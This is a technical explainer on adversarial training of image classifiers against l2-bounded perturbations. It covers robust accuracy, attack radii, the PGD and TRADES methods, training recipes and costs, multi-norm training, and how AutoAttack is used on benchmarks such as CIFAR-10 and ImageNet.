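# Adversarial training against l2-bounded attacks, and why its robust accuracy stalls below the theoretical limit

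## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust in l2 distance?

Adversarial training trains an image classifier, usually a neural network, to withstand small changes that an attacker has chosen to cause a mistake. During training, a simulated attacker alters images as harmfully as it can within a fixed limit, and the network trains on the altered images. The hope is that the finished network will also withstand other attackers under the same limit. A limit is necessary because the attacker could otherwise replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. One common choice is to cap the Euclidean distance, or l2 distance, between the original image and the altered one.

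Much of the research measures progress on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing.

### Adversarial examples

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network labels "whale". The paper's algorithm computes a faint pattern for that network and photograph. When the pattern is added, the network labels the result "turtle", though the two pictures look alike to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for such images. It shows several correctly recognised photographs that were altered so that a network labelled them all "ostrich".

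Random noise does far less harm than perturbations tailored to the network. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, and the network still classified about half correctly. Tailored perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Since a classifier can tolerate large random noise and still fail against a much smaller change in a harmful direction, any useful definition of robustness has to cover the worst change available to the attacker.

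### The l2 ball and robust accuracy

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them, and the convention here is to scale each to lie between 0 and 1. Write the image as $x$ and the attacker's change, the perturbation, as $\delta$, a list of the same length $d$. The l2 norm of the perturbation is its Euclidean length:

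$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}.$$

All images that the attacker can reach with a perturbation no longer than $\varepsilon$ form a ball around $x$:

$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x+\delta : \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

A threat model specifies what the attacker may do. In this one, the attacker may add any perturbation within the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, as long as every value in the resulting image stays between 0 and 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, also assumes that the attacker knows the network completely.

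Suppose $S$ is a set of $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and $f$ is the classifier. Clean accuracy is the ordinary score, the share of unperturbed images that $f$ labels correctly:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f;S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\right].$$

The bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy asks for more. In the form that Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give it, an image counts only if the label is right everywhere in the ball:

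$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f;S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(\tilde x)=y_i\ \text{ for all } \tilde x\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)\right].$$

An image counts as an error if the classifier mislabels any point in the ball around it. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the ball contains $x_i$ itself. It also cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. At $\varepsilon=0$ the two accuracies are equal.

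The formula works on training images as well as on test images, and the difference between the two results is the robust generalisation gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_\varepsilon(f)=\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f;S_{\text{train}})-\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f;S_{\text{test}}).$$

A network with 60% robust accuracy on both the training and test sets has no gap between them, but it fails on 40% of the images it trained on. If robust accuracy is 100% on the training set and 60% on the test set, the network has learned to classify its training images robustly, but that robustness doesn't fully generalize to new images.

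Robust accuracy also has a geometric reading. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier at a point as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label, in other words the l2 distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary. An image then counts towards $\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon$ exactly when its label is right and the boundary lies further away than $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier with two classes, which labels $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, the boundary is a flat surface and the distance has a closed form:

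$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The shortest harmful perturbation points along $w$, which is why random noise is so weak. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along $w$ shifts the classifier's score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, but one of the same length in a random direction typically shifts it by only about $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt d$, because in high dimension a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $w$. On CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so random noise typically shifts the score about 1/55 as much.

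A deep network has curved boundaries and no such formula, but the distances are short. For two undefended CIFAR-10 networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the perturbation needed to change the label averaged 2% to 3% of the image's l2 length. For two networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the figure was 0.2% to 0.3%.

### The radii in common use

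To interpret a robust accuracy figure, you need to know the attack radius, the dataset and the pixel scale. On CIFAR-10, researchers who test networks by attacking them usually use a radius of 0.5. Croce and colleagues adopt it for their l2 leaderboard, on the principle that the true label should stay the same for every image within that radius of the original. Some papers, such as *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, use 128/255 instead, which is about 0.502 and makes a negligible difference.

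The convention took time to settle and is still not universal. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) trained its CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 0.314, while *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) used 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

Work on certified accuracy, where researchers prove that no harmful perturbation exists, uses smaller radii. Prach and Lampert use 36/255, about 0.14, and call it common in the literature. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The largest of these, about 0.42, is still below the 0.5 that is standard for attacks.

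On ImageNet, a common choice of l2 radius is 3.0. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained at that radius in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, with pixel values between 0 and 1. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) used the same radius to compare architectures, selecting from a public collection of models that covers l2 radii from 0.25 to 5. The choice is a convention among researchers who study such models rather than a benchmark rule, since the ImageNet radius in the paper by Croce and colleagues is for the l-infinity norm.

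The ImageNet budget of 3.0 is six times the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, but it changes each value slightly less when spread evenly over an image. An ImageNet image at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so each changes by about 2/255, compared with 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet results of Engstrom and colleagues show how far clean and robust accuracy can differ at this radius. With ordinary training, ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, reached 76.13% accuracy on clean images and 0.13% under attack. Adversarial training changed these figures to 57.90% and 35.16%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups selected ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird", the adversarially trained version reached 81.91% under attack at the same radius. Robust accuracy therefore depends heavily on how hard the classes are to tell apart, so a score on one dataset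 is a poor guide to the score on another.

### How the l2 limit differs from the l-infinity limit

Much of the best-known evidence on adversarial training comes from the l-infinity threat model, which limits how much any single pixel value can change but not how many values change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivated this model by the precision at which cameras and files store images. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation that stays below that precision in every value. The radii used in practice are larger, usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and papers such as *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) test at both l2 radius 0.5 and l-infinity radius 8/255.

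These two numbers, 0.5 and 0.031, do not measure the same thing, and neither attacker is simply the stronger one. An l-infinity attacker who uses the whole allowance moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 and lands on a corner of the permitted region, which is a cube. The l2 norm of that perturbation is

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74,$$

about three and a half times the l2 budget of 0.5. An l2 attacker who wants to change every value equally has to stop at 2.3/255. But the l2 attacker is free to spend the budget unevenly and can leave most of the image alone while altering a few values a great deal, which the l-infinity rule forbids.

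| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | l2 norm | Allowed at l2 radius 0.5 | Allowed at l-infinity radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values by 2/255 | 0.43 | yes | yes |
| All 3,072 values by 8/255 | 1.74 | no | yes |
| 254 values by 8/255 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| 100 values by 12/255 | 0.47 | yes | no |
| One value by 127/255 | 0.50 | yes | no |

Neither region contains the other, so each attacker can make perturbations that the other can't. The l-infinity cube would fit inside the l2 ball only if the cube's radius shrank to 2.3/255, and the l2 ball would fit inside the cube only if the ball's radius shrank to 8/255, or 0.031.

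Whether an l-infinity or an l2 attacker does more damage depends on the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues worked through the linear case for l-infinity. If the weights in $w$ have average size $m$, an attacker who moves each of the $d$ pixel values by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m d$, which grows in proportion to $d$. An l2 attacker shifts it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which for weights of equal size is $\varepsilon m\sqrt d$ and grows only with the square root of $d$. For a linear classifier that weighs all 3,072 values equally, the l-infinity attacker at 8/255 therefore shifts the score 3.5 times as far as the l2 attacker at 0.5. If the classifier instead puts all its weight on one value, the l2 attacker shifts the score 16 times as far as the l-infinity attacker. Real networks lie between these extremes, so a finding about l-infinity robustness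 needs separate confirmation for l2.

Both norms only roughly measure how different two images look to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large l2 distance but hardly any visible difference. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small perturbations in these norms as necessary, but not sufficient, for robustness in general.

### Why attacks overstate robust accuracy and proofs understate it

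The definition of robust accuracy covers every point in a ball, and nobody can check infinitely many points one by one. There is probably no shortcut that always works either. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Published figures are therefore estimates, and whether they are too high or too low depends on how the researchers obtained them.

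Most robust accuracy figures come from attacks. A typical attack, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), starts near the image and takes repeated steps inside the ball in directions that raise the network's error. Finding a misclassified point proves that the image is not robust. If the attack finds none, the image counts as robust, although a better attack might have succeeded. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

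The error can be large when the attack is weak. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the robustness of the same CIFAR-10 network with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and with their own algorithm, which searches better. The network appeared to tolerate perturbations of 12% of the image's length under the first method, but only 2.3% under the second. Four years later, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with several established ones, including PGD, on networks that included some trained for l2 robustness. Robust accuracy was often clearly lower under the new attack.

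Standard test suites such as AutoAttack have since narrowed the gap, at least for conventional networks. One l-infinity entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 66.58% under the standard test and 66.56% when its authors' additional attack is included, a difference of two images in 10,000. Such agreement between attacks is reassuring but not proof, since they may all miss the same adversarial examples.

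Proofs, by contrast, can underestimate robustness. One kind uses the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose the correct class scores higher than the next-highest class by a margin $M$. Moving the image by a distance $r$ can shrink this margin by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,r$, so no perturbation shorter than $M/(\sqrt2\,L)$ can change the label. For a network with $L=1$, certifying an image requires a margin of about 0.20 at a radius of 36/255 and 0.71 at a radius of 0.5.

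If the margin is large enough, the image is robust beyond doubt. If it is too small, the image may be robust anyway, because the network may change more slowly around it than the worst case allows, but it does not count. Certified accuracy is the share of images that pass, and the true value lies between the two estimates:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

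The lower estimate is often useless for an ordinary network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit, notes that a standard network may have a much larger margin at an image than these networks do, yet lose it within a far shorter distance. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their benchmark because certificates often fall well below the true value, especially when the network was not trained for certification.

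A certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and an attack accuracy at radius 0.5 thus should not be compared directly, because the radii differ and certification gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. When the robust generalisation gap is calculated from attack accuracies on the training and test sets, both accuracies are upper bounds, so the gap may be too large or too small.

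On CIFAR-10, the best networks trained against l2 attacks correctly label roughly 85% of test images under attack at l2 radius 0.5. Yet calculations on the same dataset show that a classifier exists with no robust error on the training images at that radius and well beyond it.

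## How is adversarial training run under an l2 bound?

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until a loss is small. For classifiers the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Ordinary training computes this loss on the images as they are, adversarial training on the most harmful image in the ball around each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem, which for an l2 attacker reads

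$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. If the inner maximum for an image is below $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, the correct label has more than half the probability at every point of the ball, so no allowed perturbation can change the model's prediction.

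Training minimises a loss as a substitute for the number of errors, which changes in jumps and so gives no gradient to follow. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that minimising the number of errors directly is NP-hard in general, even at $\varepsilon=0$.

### Why training on an approximate worst case works

To lower the inner maximum, the trainer needs its gradient with respect to the weights. This looks awkward, because the worst perturbation itself changes whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, removes the difficulty. If $\delta^*$ is a worst perturbation for the current weights, then

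$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)=\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y\big).$$

A small change in the weights changes the loss at the current worst-case perturbation $\delta^*$ and also shifts $\delta^*$ slightly. The effect of this shift on the loss is negligible to first order, because no small permitted move away from a maximum raises the loss appreciably. The trainer can therefore find $\delta^*$, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step on the perturbed image.

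Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, so the case for the method is largely experimental. The version in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, which holds for the simple Gaussian model in that paper but not for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues use a version that does not require convexity, but they note that common network components make the loss non-differentiable at some points and that the attack finds only an approximate maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also says that the theorem does not strictly apply.

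Mądry and colleagues ran PGD under the l-infinity norm from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. If most of the maxima an attack can find are about equally harmful, it matters little which one the trainer uses. The loss on attacked images also fell steadily during training. These experiments cannot rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that gradient steps never reach, and they provide no direct evidence about l2.

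*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* provides some indirect support for l2. Its network trained only against a ten-step attack, yet it kept 84.86% accuracy at the same radius under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. The network's robustness therefore extends beyond the attack it trained on.

The approximation can still be too crude. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single-step attack at a large l-infinity radius, the network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations the attack produced and had no robustness against PGD.

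### The l2 attack, step by step

PGD takes an image $x$, its label $y$, a radius $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps. Under an l2 bound, it runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $g=\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$.
3. Divide the gradient by its own l2 norm and take a step of length $\alpha$ in that direction: $u=\delta+\alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$.
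4. If $\|u\|_2>\varepsilon$, project $u$ back onto the ball by rescaling it: $\delta=u\cdot\min(1,\ \varepsilon/\|u\|_2)$.
5. Clip every value of $x+\delta$ to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is a valid image.
6. Return to line 2 until the steps run out.

In a two-pixel example, the ball has radius $\varepsilon=0.5$, the step size is $\alpha=0.2$, the current perturbation is $(0.4,\ 0)$ and the gradient is $(3,\ 4)$. The gradient has norm 5, so the unit direction is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and the step is $(0.12,\ 0.16)$. Adding the step to the perturbation gives $(0.52,\ 0.16)$, which has norm 0.544 and is outside the ball. The attack therefore multiplies both entries by $0.5/0.544$, which gives about $(0.478,\ 0.147)$.

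If the first pixel of the original image were 0.7, the perturbation would raise it to 1.178. Clipping it to 1 leaves a perturbation of $(0.3,\ 0.147)$ with norm 0.334. Clipping never lengthens a perturbation, because the original pixel already lies in the valid range, so the result stays in the ball. Later steps of the attack can then change other pixels more without exceeding the bound.

Dividing by the norm keeps the step length constant. When a network is very confident in the right answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy is tiny, so an attack that used the raw gradient would hardly move. Among all steps of l2 length $\alpha$, the one in the direction $g/\|g\|_2$ also raises the loss most, as long as the loss is roughly linear over that distance.

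Under an l-infinity bound, the attacker can move every pixel by the full $\alpha$ in one step, so the best step uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In the example, the sign step is $(0.2,\ 0.2)$, which moves both pixels equally, whereas the l2 step moved the second pixel further because its gradient was larger. The sign step leads to $(0.6,\ 0.2)$, and projection onto the l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 then clips each entry separately to give $(0.5,\ 0.2)$.

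*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* gives the PGD formula with a sign step, although the paper also covers l2 training. Its l2 step size of 32/255 makes sense only with the normalised gradient, because a sign step of that size on a CIFAR-10 image would have an l2 length of about 7, fourteen times the radius.

A single random start per image is enough during training because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, each image gets a new random start on every pass through the data.

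### The exact solution for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes the inner maximum has a formula, and it shows what adversarial training does to the weights. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and define the margin as $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. A perturbation changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is never below $-\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, and the perturbation

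$$\delta^*=-\varepsilon\, y\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}$$

reaches that bound. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=m-\varepsilon\|w\|_2.$$

With $w=(3,4)$, $b=-0.8$ and a positive image $x=(0.6,\ 0.5)$, the margin is 3. The worst attack at radius 0.5 moves the image to $(0.3,\ 0.1)$, which reduces the margin by $0.5\times5=2.5$ to 0.5, so the classifier still labels the image correctly.

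For a classifier with the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, adversarial training therefore minimises

$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_2)}\right)$$

averaged over the images. The norm of $w$ now counts against the classifier. This resembles weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights a little at each update, but the penalty sits inside the loss. For an image with plenty of margin to spare, the loss is nearly flat and the pressure to shrink $w$ almost vanishes. Weight decay has no such exemption.

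Scaling up the classifier's weights does not remove the penalty either. Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles both the margin and the amount the attacker can subtract. This lowers the loss only for images that already lie further than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary on the correct side, and raises it for the others. Training therefore favours boundaries that lie at least $\varepsilon$ from as many images as possible.

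The gradient of a linear classifier points in the same direction everywhere, so one normalised step of length $\varepsilon$ from the original image finds the exact worst case. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, so the attack takes several shorter steps.

### The TRADES loss

Many strong recipes replace the min-max loss with TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed. It splits the loss into a part for accuracy and a part for stability:

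$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c p_c\ln(p_c/q_c)$ over the classes $c$, which measures how far the probabilities $q$ depart from $p$. The attacker now looks for the perturbation that changes the network's prediction most, regardless of the correct label.

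Suppose there are two classes and the network assigns probability 0.9 to the correct one on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. The plain adversarial loss is $-\ln 0.6\approx0.51$. The TRADES loss with $\beta=5$ is the clean loss plus a penalty for the change in prediction, or $0.11+5\times0.23\approx1.24$, although both predictions are right. If the probability were 0.6 on both images, the penalty would be zero and the whole loss would be 0.51. The penalty therefore discourages change under attack, while only the clean term pushes the prediction towards the label.

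The divergence reaches its minimum of zero at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero, and an attack that started there would have no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the image before the first step.

The weight $\beta$ controls how heavily the loss penalizes predictions that change when the input is perturbed. At $\beta=0$ the loss is that of ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows, the loss comes to favor stable predictions over correct ones, and a network that gave the same answer for every image would have a stability penalty of zero. On CIFAR-10 at l-infinity radius 0.031, Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5. Accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.53% to 44.68% and 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 87.01% and 81.72%.

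Raising the weight $\beta$ does not always increase robustness. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* repeated the comparison under l-infinity attacks with a million synthetic images added to the training set. Robust accuracy peaked at 63.35% with $\beta=5$ and was slightly lower, 63.19%, with $\beta=8$.

### A strong l2 recipe in full

The same paper gives one of the strongest published recipes for l2 training on CIFAR-10. Its largest network used these settings:

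| Setting | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-70-16 | 70 layers, 16 times the basic width, 267 million weights |
| Activation | SiLU | A smooth function in place of the usual one with a kink at zero |
| Loss | TRADES, $\beta=5$ | Clean loss plus five times the instability under attack |
| Attack | 10 PGD steps of 32/255 | Radius 128/255 |
| Images | 20% real, 80% synthetic | A diffusion model supplied 50 million synthetic images |
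| Batch size | 1,024 | Number of images per weight update |
| Length | 2,000 epochs | One epoch is 50,000 images |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent with Nesterov momentum 0.9 | Each update keeps much of the direction of earlier ones |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | Mild shrinking of all weights |
| Learning rate | Cyclic, cosine-shaped, initial value 0.2 | Size of the weight updates over the run |
| Weight averaging | Decay rate 0.995 | A running average of the weights |
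| Label smoothing | 0.1 | A target of about 0.9 for the correct class instead of 1 |

The attack's ten steps of 32/255 add up to two and a half times the radius, so it can move from the centre of the ball to its edge in four steps and use the other six to search along the edge. At this averaging rate, each update contributes 0.5% to the running average, which therefore reflects roughly the last few hundred updates and smooths out their fluctuations.

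The diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in stages, was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. It generated each image for a specified class, which served as the label. Each epoch used 10,000 real and 40,000 synthetic images. Over 2,000 epochs, the classifier trained on each real image about 400 times and each synthetic image less than twice on average.

The recipe also shifts and mirrors images at random, as most CIFAR-10 training does. For early stopping, it sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them after every epoch, and keeps the version of the network that scores best on them. Some other recipes perturb the network's weights as well as the images during training, a method called adversarial weight perturbation.

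The published tests behind these choices used l-infinity attacks. Label smoothing of 0.1, for example, raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35% at l-infinity radius 8/255, and $\beta=5$ outperformed the other values tested by similarly small margins. The l2 network then used the same settings. They evidently work well, but a search under l2 attacks might have led to different ones.

Smaller l2 experiments train less, and some also use a lighter attack. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) keeps the same radius of 128/255 and step size of 32/255. It trains for 110 or 200 epochs on batches of 128 images, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and is divided by ten twice late in the run. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* uses a lighter attack of three steps, each two thirds of the radius. Its ImageNet networks trained for 90 epochs,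 which took one to four days, while its CIFAR-10 networks used nearly the same configuration and took about two hours at most. Papers that report "l2 adversarial training" at radius 0.5 may therefore describe runs that use very different amounts of compute.

### What the training costs

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

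The factor follows from a rough count of compute. Running an image forward through the network takes one unit, computing the gradient back to the pixels takes about one more, and computing the gradient for the weights takes another, so an ordinary update takes three units. Ten attack steps take 20 units, and a TRADES update on both the clean and the attacked image takes six, for a total of 26 units, or 8.7 times the compute of an ordinary update. Bartoldson and colleagues worked under the l-infinity norm, but the count is the same for l2 because dividing a gradient by its norm takes almost no time.

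Each epoch of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary epoch, so 2,000 epochs take as much as 18,000 epochs of ordinary training of the same network. The run in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used eight A100 data-centre processors. Bartoldson and colleagues later scaled up the recipe for l-infinity training to 300 million synthetic images. Their best network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train.

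A single-step attack would remove most of this extra computation, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, an abrupt failure in which the network keeps its high clean accuracy while its robust accuracy drops to almost nothing. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks with single-step attacks at an l-infinity radius of 12/255. The plain method, with or without a random start, produced networks with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two modified single-step methods avoided the collapse and reached 30.17% and 32.13%. These figures are for l-infinity and do not show how often the failure occurs at l2 radius 0.5.

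### Getting l2 robustness by training on other norms

A network can also become robust to l2 attacks without being trained on them. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained on l-infinity attacks at radius 8/255 and on l1 attacks at radius 12. The l1 norm sums the absolute changes to all pixel values, so an l1 attack works best when it concentrates on a few pixels, while an l-infinity attack works best when it changes many. An l2 attack spreads its changes more widely than an l1 attack but less widely than an l-infinity attack.

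For linear classifiers, robustness to both extremes guarantees l2 robustness. The best l1 attack puts its whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight and lowers the margin by $\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$, where $\|w\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute weight. The best l-infinity attack lowers it by $\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the margin $m$ survives both, then $\|w\|_\infty\le m/\varepsilon_1$ and $\|w\|_1\le m/\varepsilon_\infty$. Since $\|w\|_2^2\le\|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty$ for any $w$, the distance to the boundary satisfies

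$$\frac{m}{\|w\|_2}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}=\sqrt{12\times\tfrac{8}{255}}\approx0.614,$$

which is more than the 0.5 that the benchmark demands.

The theorem that Croce and Hein use gives the exact radius. It rests on a geometric fact: the points that a linear classifier assigns to one class fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. If both the l1 ball and the l-infinity ball lie on the correct side, so does every point on a line between them. The region of guaranteed robustness is therefore the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex shape that contains both. The largest l2 ball inside it has the radius

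$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-a+a^2}},$$

where $a$ is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. Croce and Hein print the value as 0.6178, although inserting their radii into the formula gives 0.614. The difference is immaterial here. Without the help of linearity, robustness in the two balls guarantees only the l2 ball that fits inside their union, and its radius is 0.2188.

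A deep network is not linear, so whether the larger radius applies to it is a matter for experiment. Croce and Hein's method, called E-AT, attacks each batch of images under one of the two norms, choosing more often the norm under which the network currently makes more errors. It costs about as much as training on a single norm. They compared it with single-norm training on ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers:

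| Attacks used in training | Clean accuracy | l2, radius 0.5 | l-infinity, radius 8/255 | l1, radius 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 only | 88.9% | 68.7% | 27.3% | 25.3% |
| l-infinity only | 84.0% | 59.7% | 48.1% | 6.3% |
| l1 only | 85.9% | 64.9% | 22.1% | 59.5% |
| l1 and l-infinity (E-AT) | 81.9% | 66.4% | 43.0% | 53.0% |

E-AT comes within 2.3 points of direct l2 training on l2 attacks, but its clean accuracy is seven points lower. Training on l1 attacks alone already gives 64.9% accuracy against l2 attacks, so adding l-infinity attacks raises it by only 1.5 points. Adding them improves robustness to l-infinity attacks more.

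Croce and Hein tested the convex-hull argument more directly by varying the two radii while keeping their product constant, from 16/255 with 6 to 4/255 with 24. The guarantee from the union alone then ranges from 0.13 to 0.44, while they calculate that the convex-hull radius stays at about 0.62. The l2 robustness of the resulting networks hardly changed, as the linear theory predicts.

E-AT can also be used to fine-tune a network that has already been trained. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a WideResNet-70-16, originally trained against l-infinity attacks, with three epochs of E-AT. Its l2 robust accuracy on 1,000 test images rose from 66.9% to 78.2%, compared with 81.7% for the same architecture trained on l2 attacks throughout. Fine-tuning for three epochs on l2 attacks instead raised it to 80.0%. On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT raised the robust accuracy of an l-infinity-trained ResNet-50 from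 17.7% to 41.1% at l2 radius 2. An l2-trained ResNet-50 scored 40.5% at that radius, though it had been trained for a larger radius of 3.

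## How high does l2 robust accuracy reach on standard benchmarks?

The best l2-trained network on RobustBench classifies 84.97% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at radius 0.5. It comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* and, as of 22 May 2026, led the list that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software. Researchers may have reported higher l2 scores without submitting their networks. The reliability of the 84.97% figure depends on the attacks used to measure it.

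### The four attacks in AutoAttack

RobustBench scores networks with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust if all four fail. Croce and colleagues describe the first attack as a version of PGD that maximises the cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size. Users therefore don't have to choose a step size, and a bad choice can make a network look more robust than it is.

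AutoAttack then repeats the search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. The logits are the scores $z$ that a network gives to the classes before it turns them into probabilities. With $z_y$ for the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If a network gives the correct class a score of 10 and the next two classes 4 and 2, the cross-entropy is about 0.003, and its gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 changes no labels, but it makes the cross-entropy and its gradient so small that a computer at ordinary precision rounds them to zero. PGD on the cross-entropy then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. The ratio is $-6/8=-0.75$ before and after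 the multiplication, so the second search works equally well on both versions.

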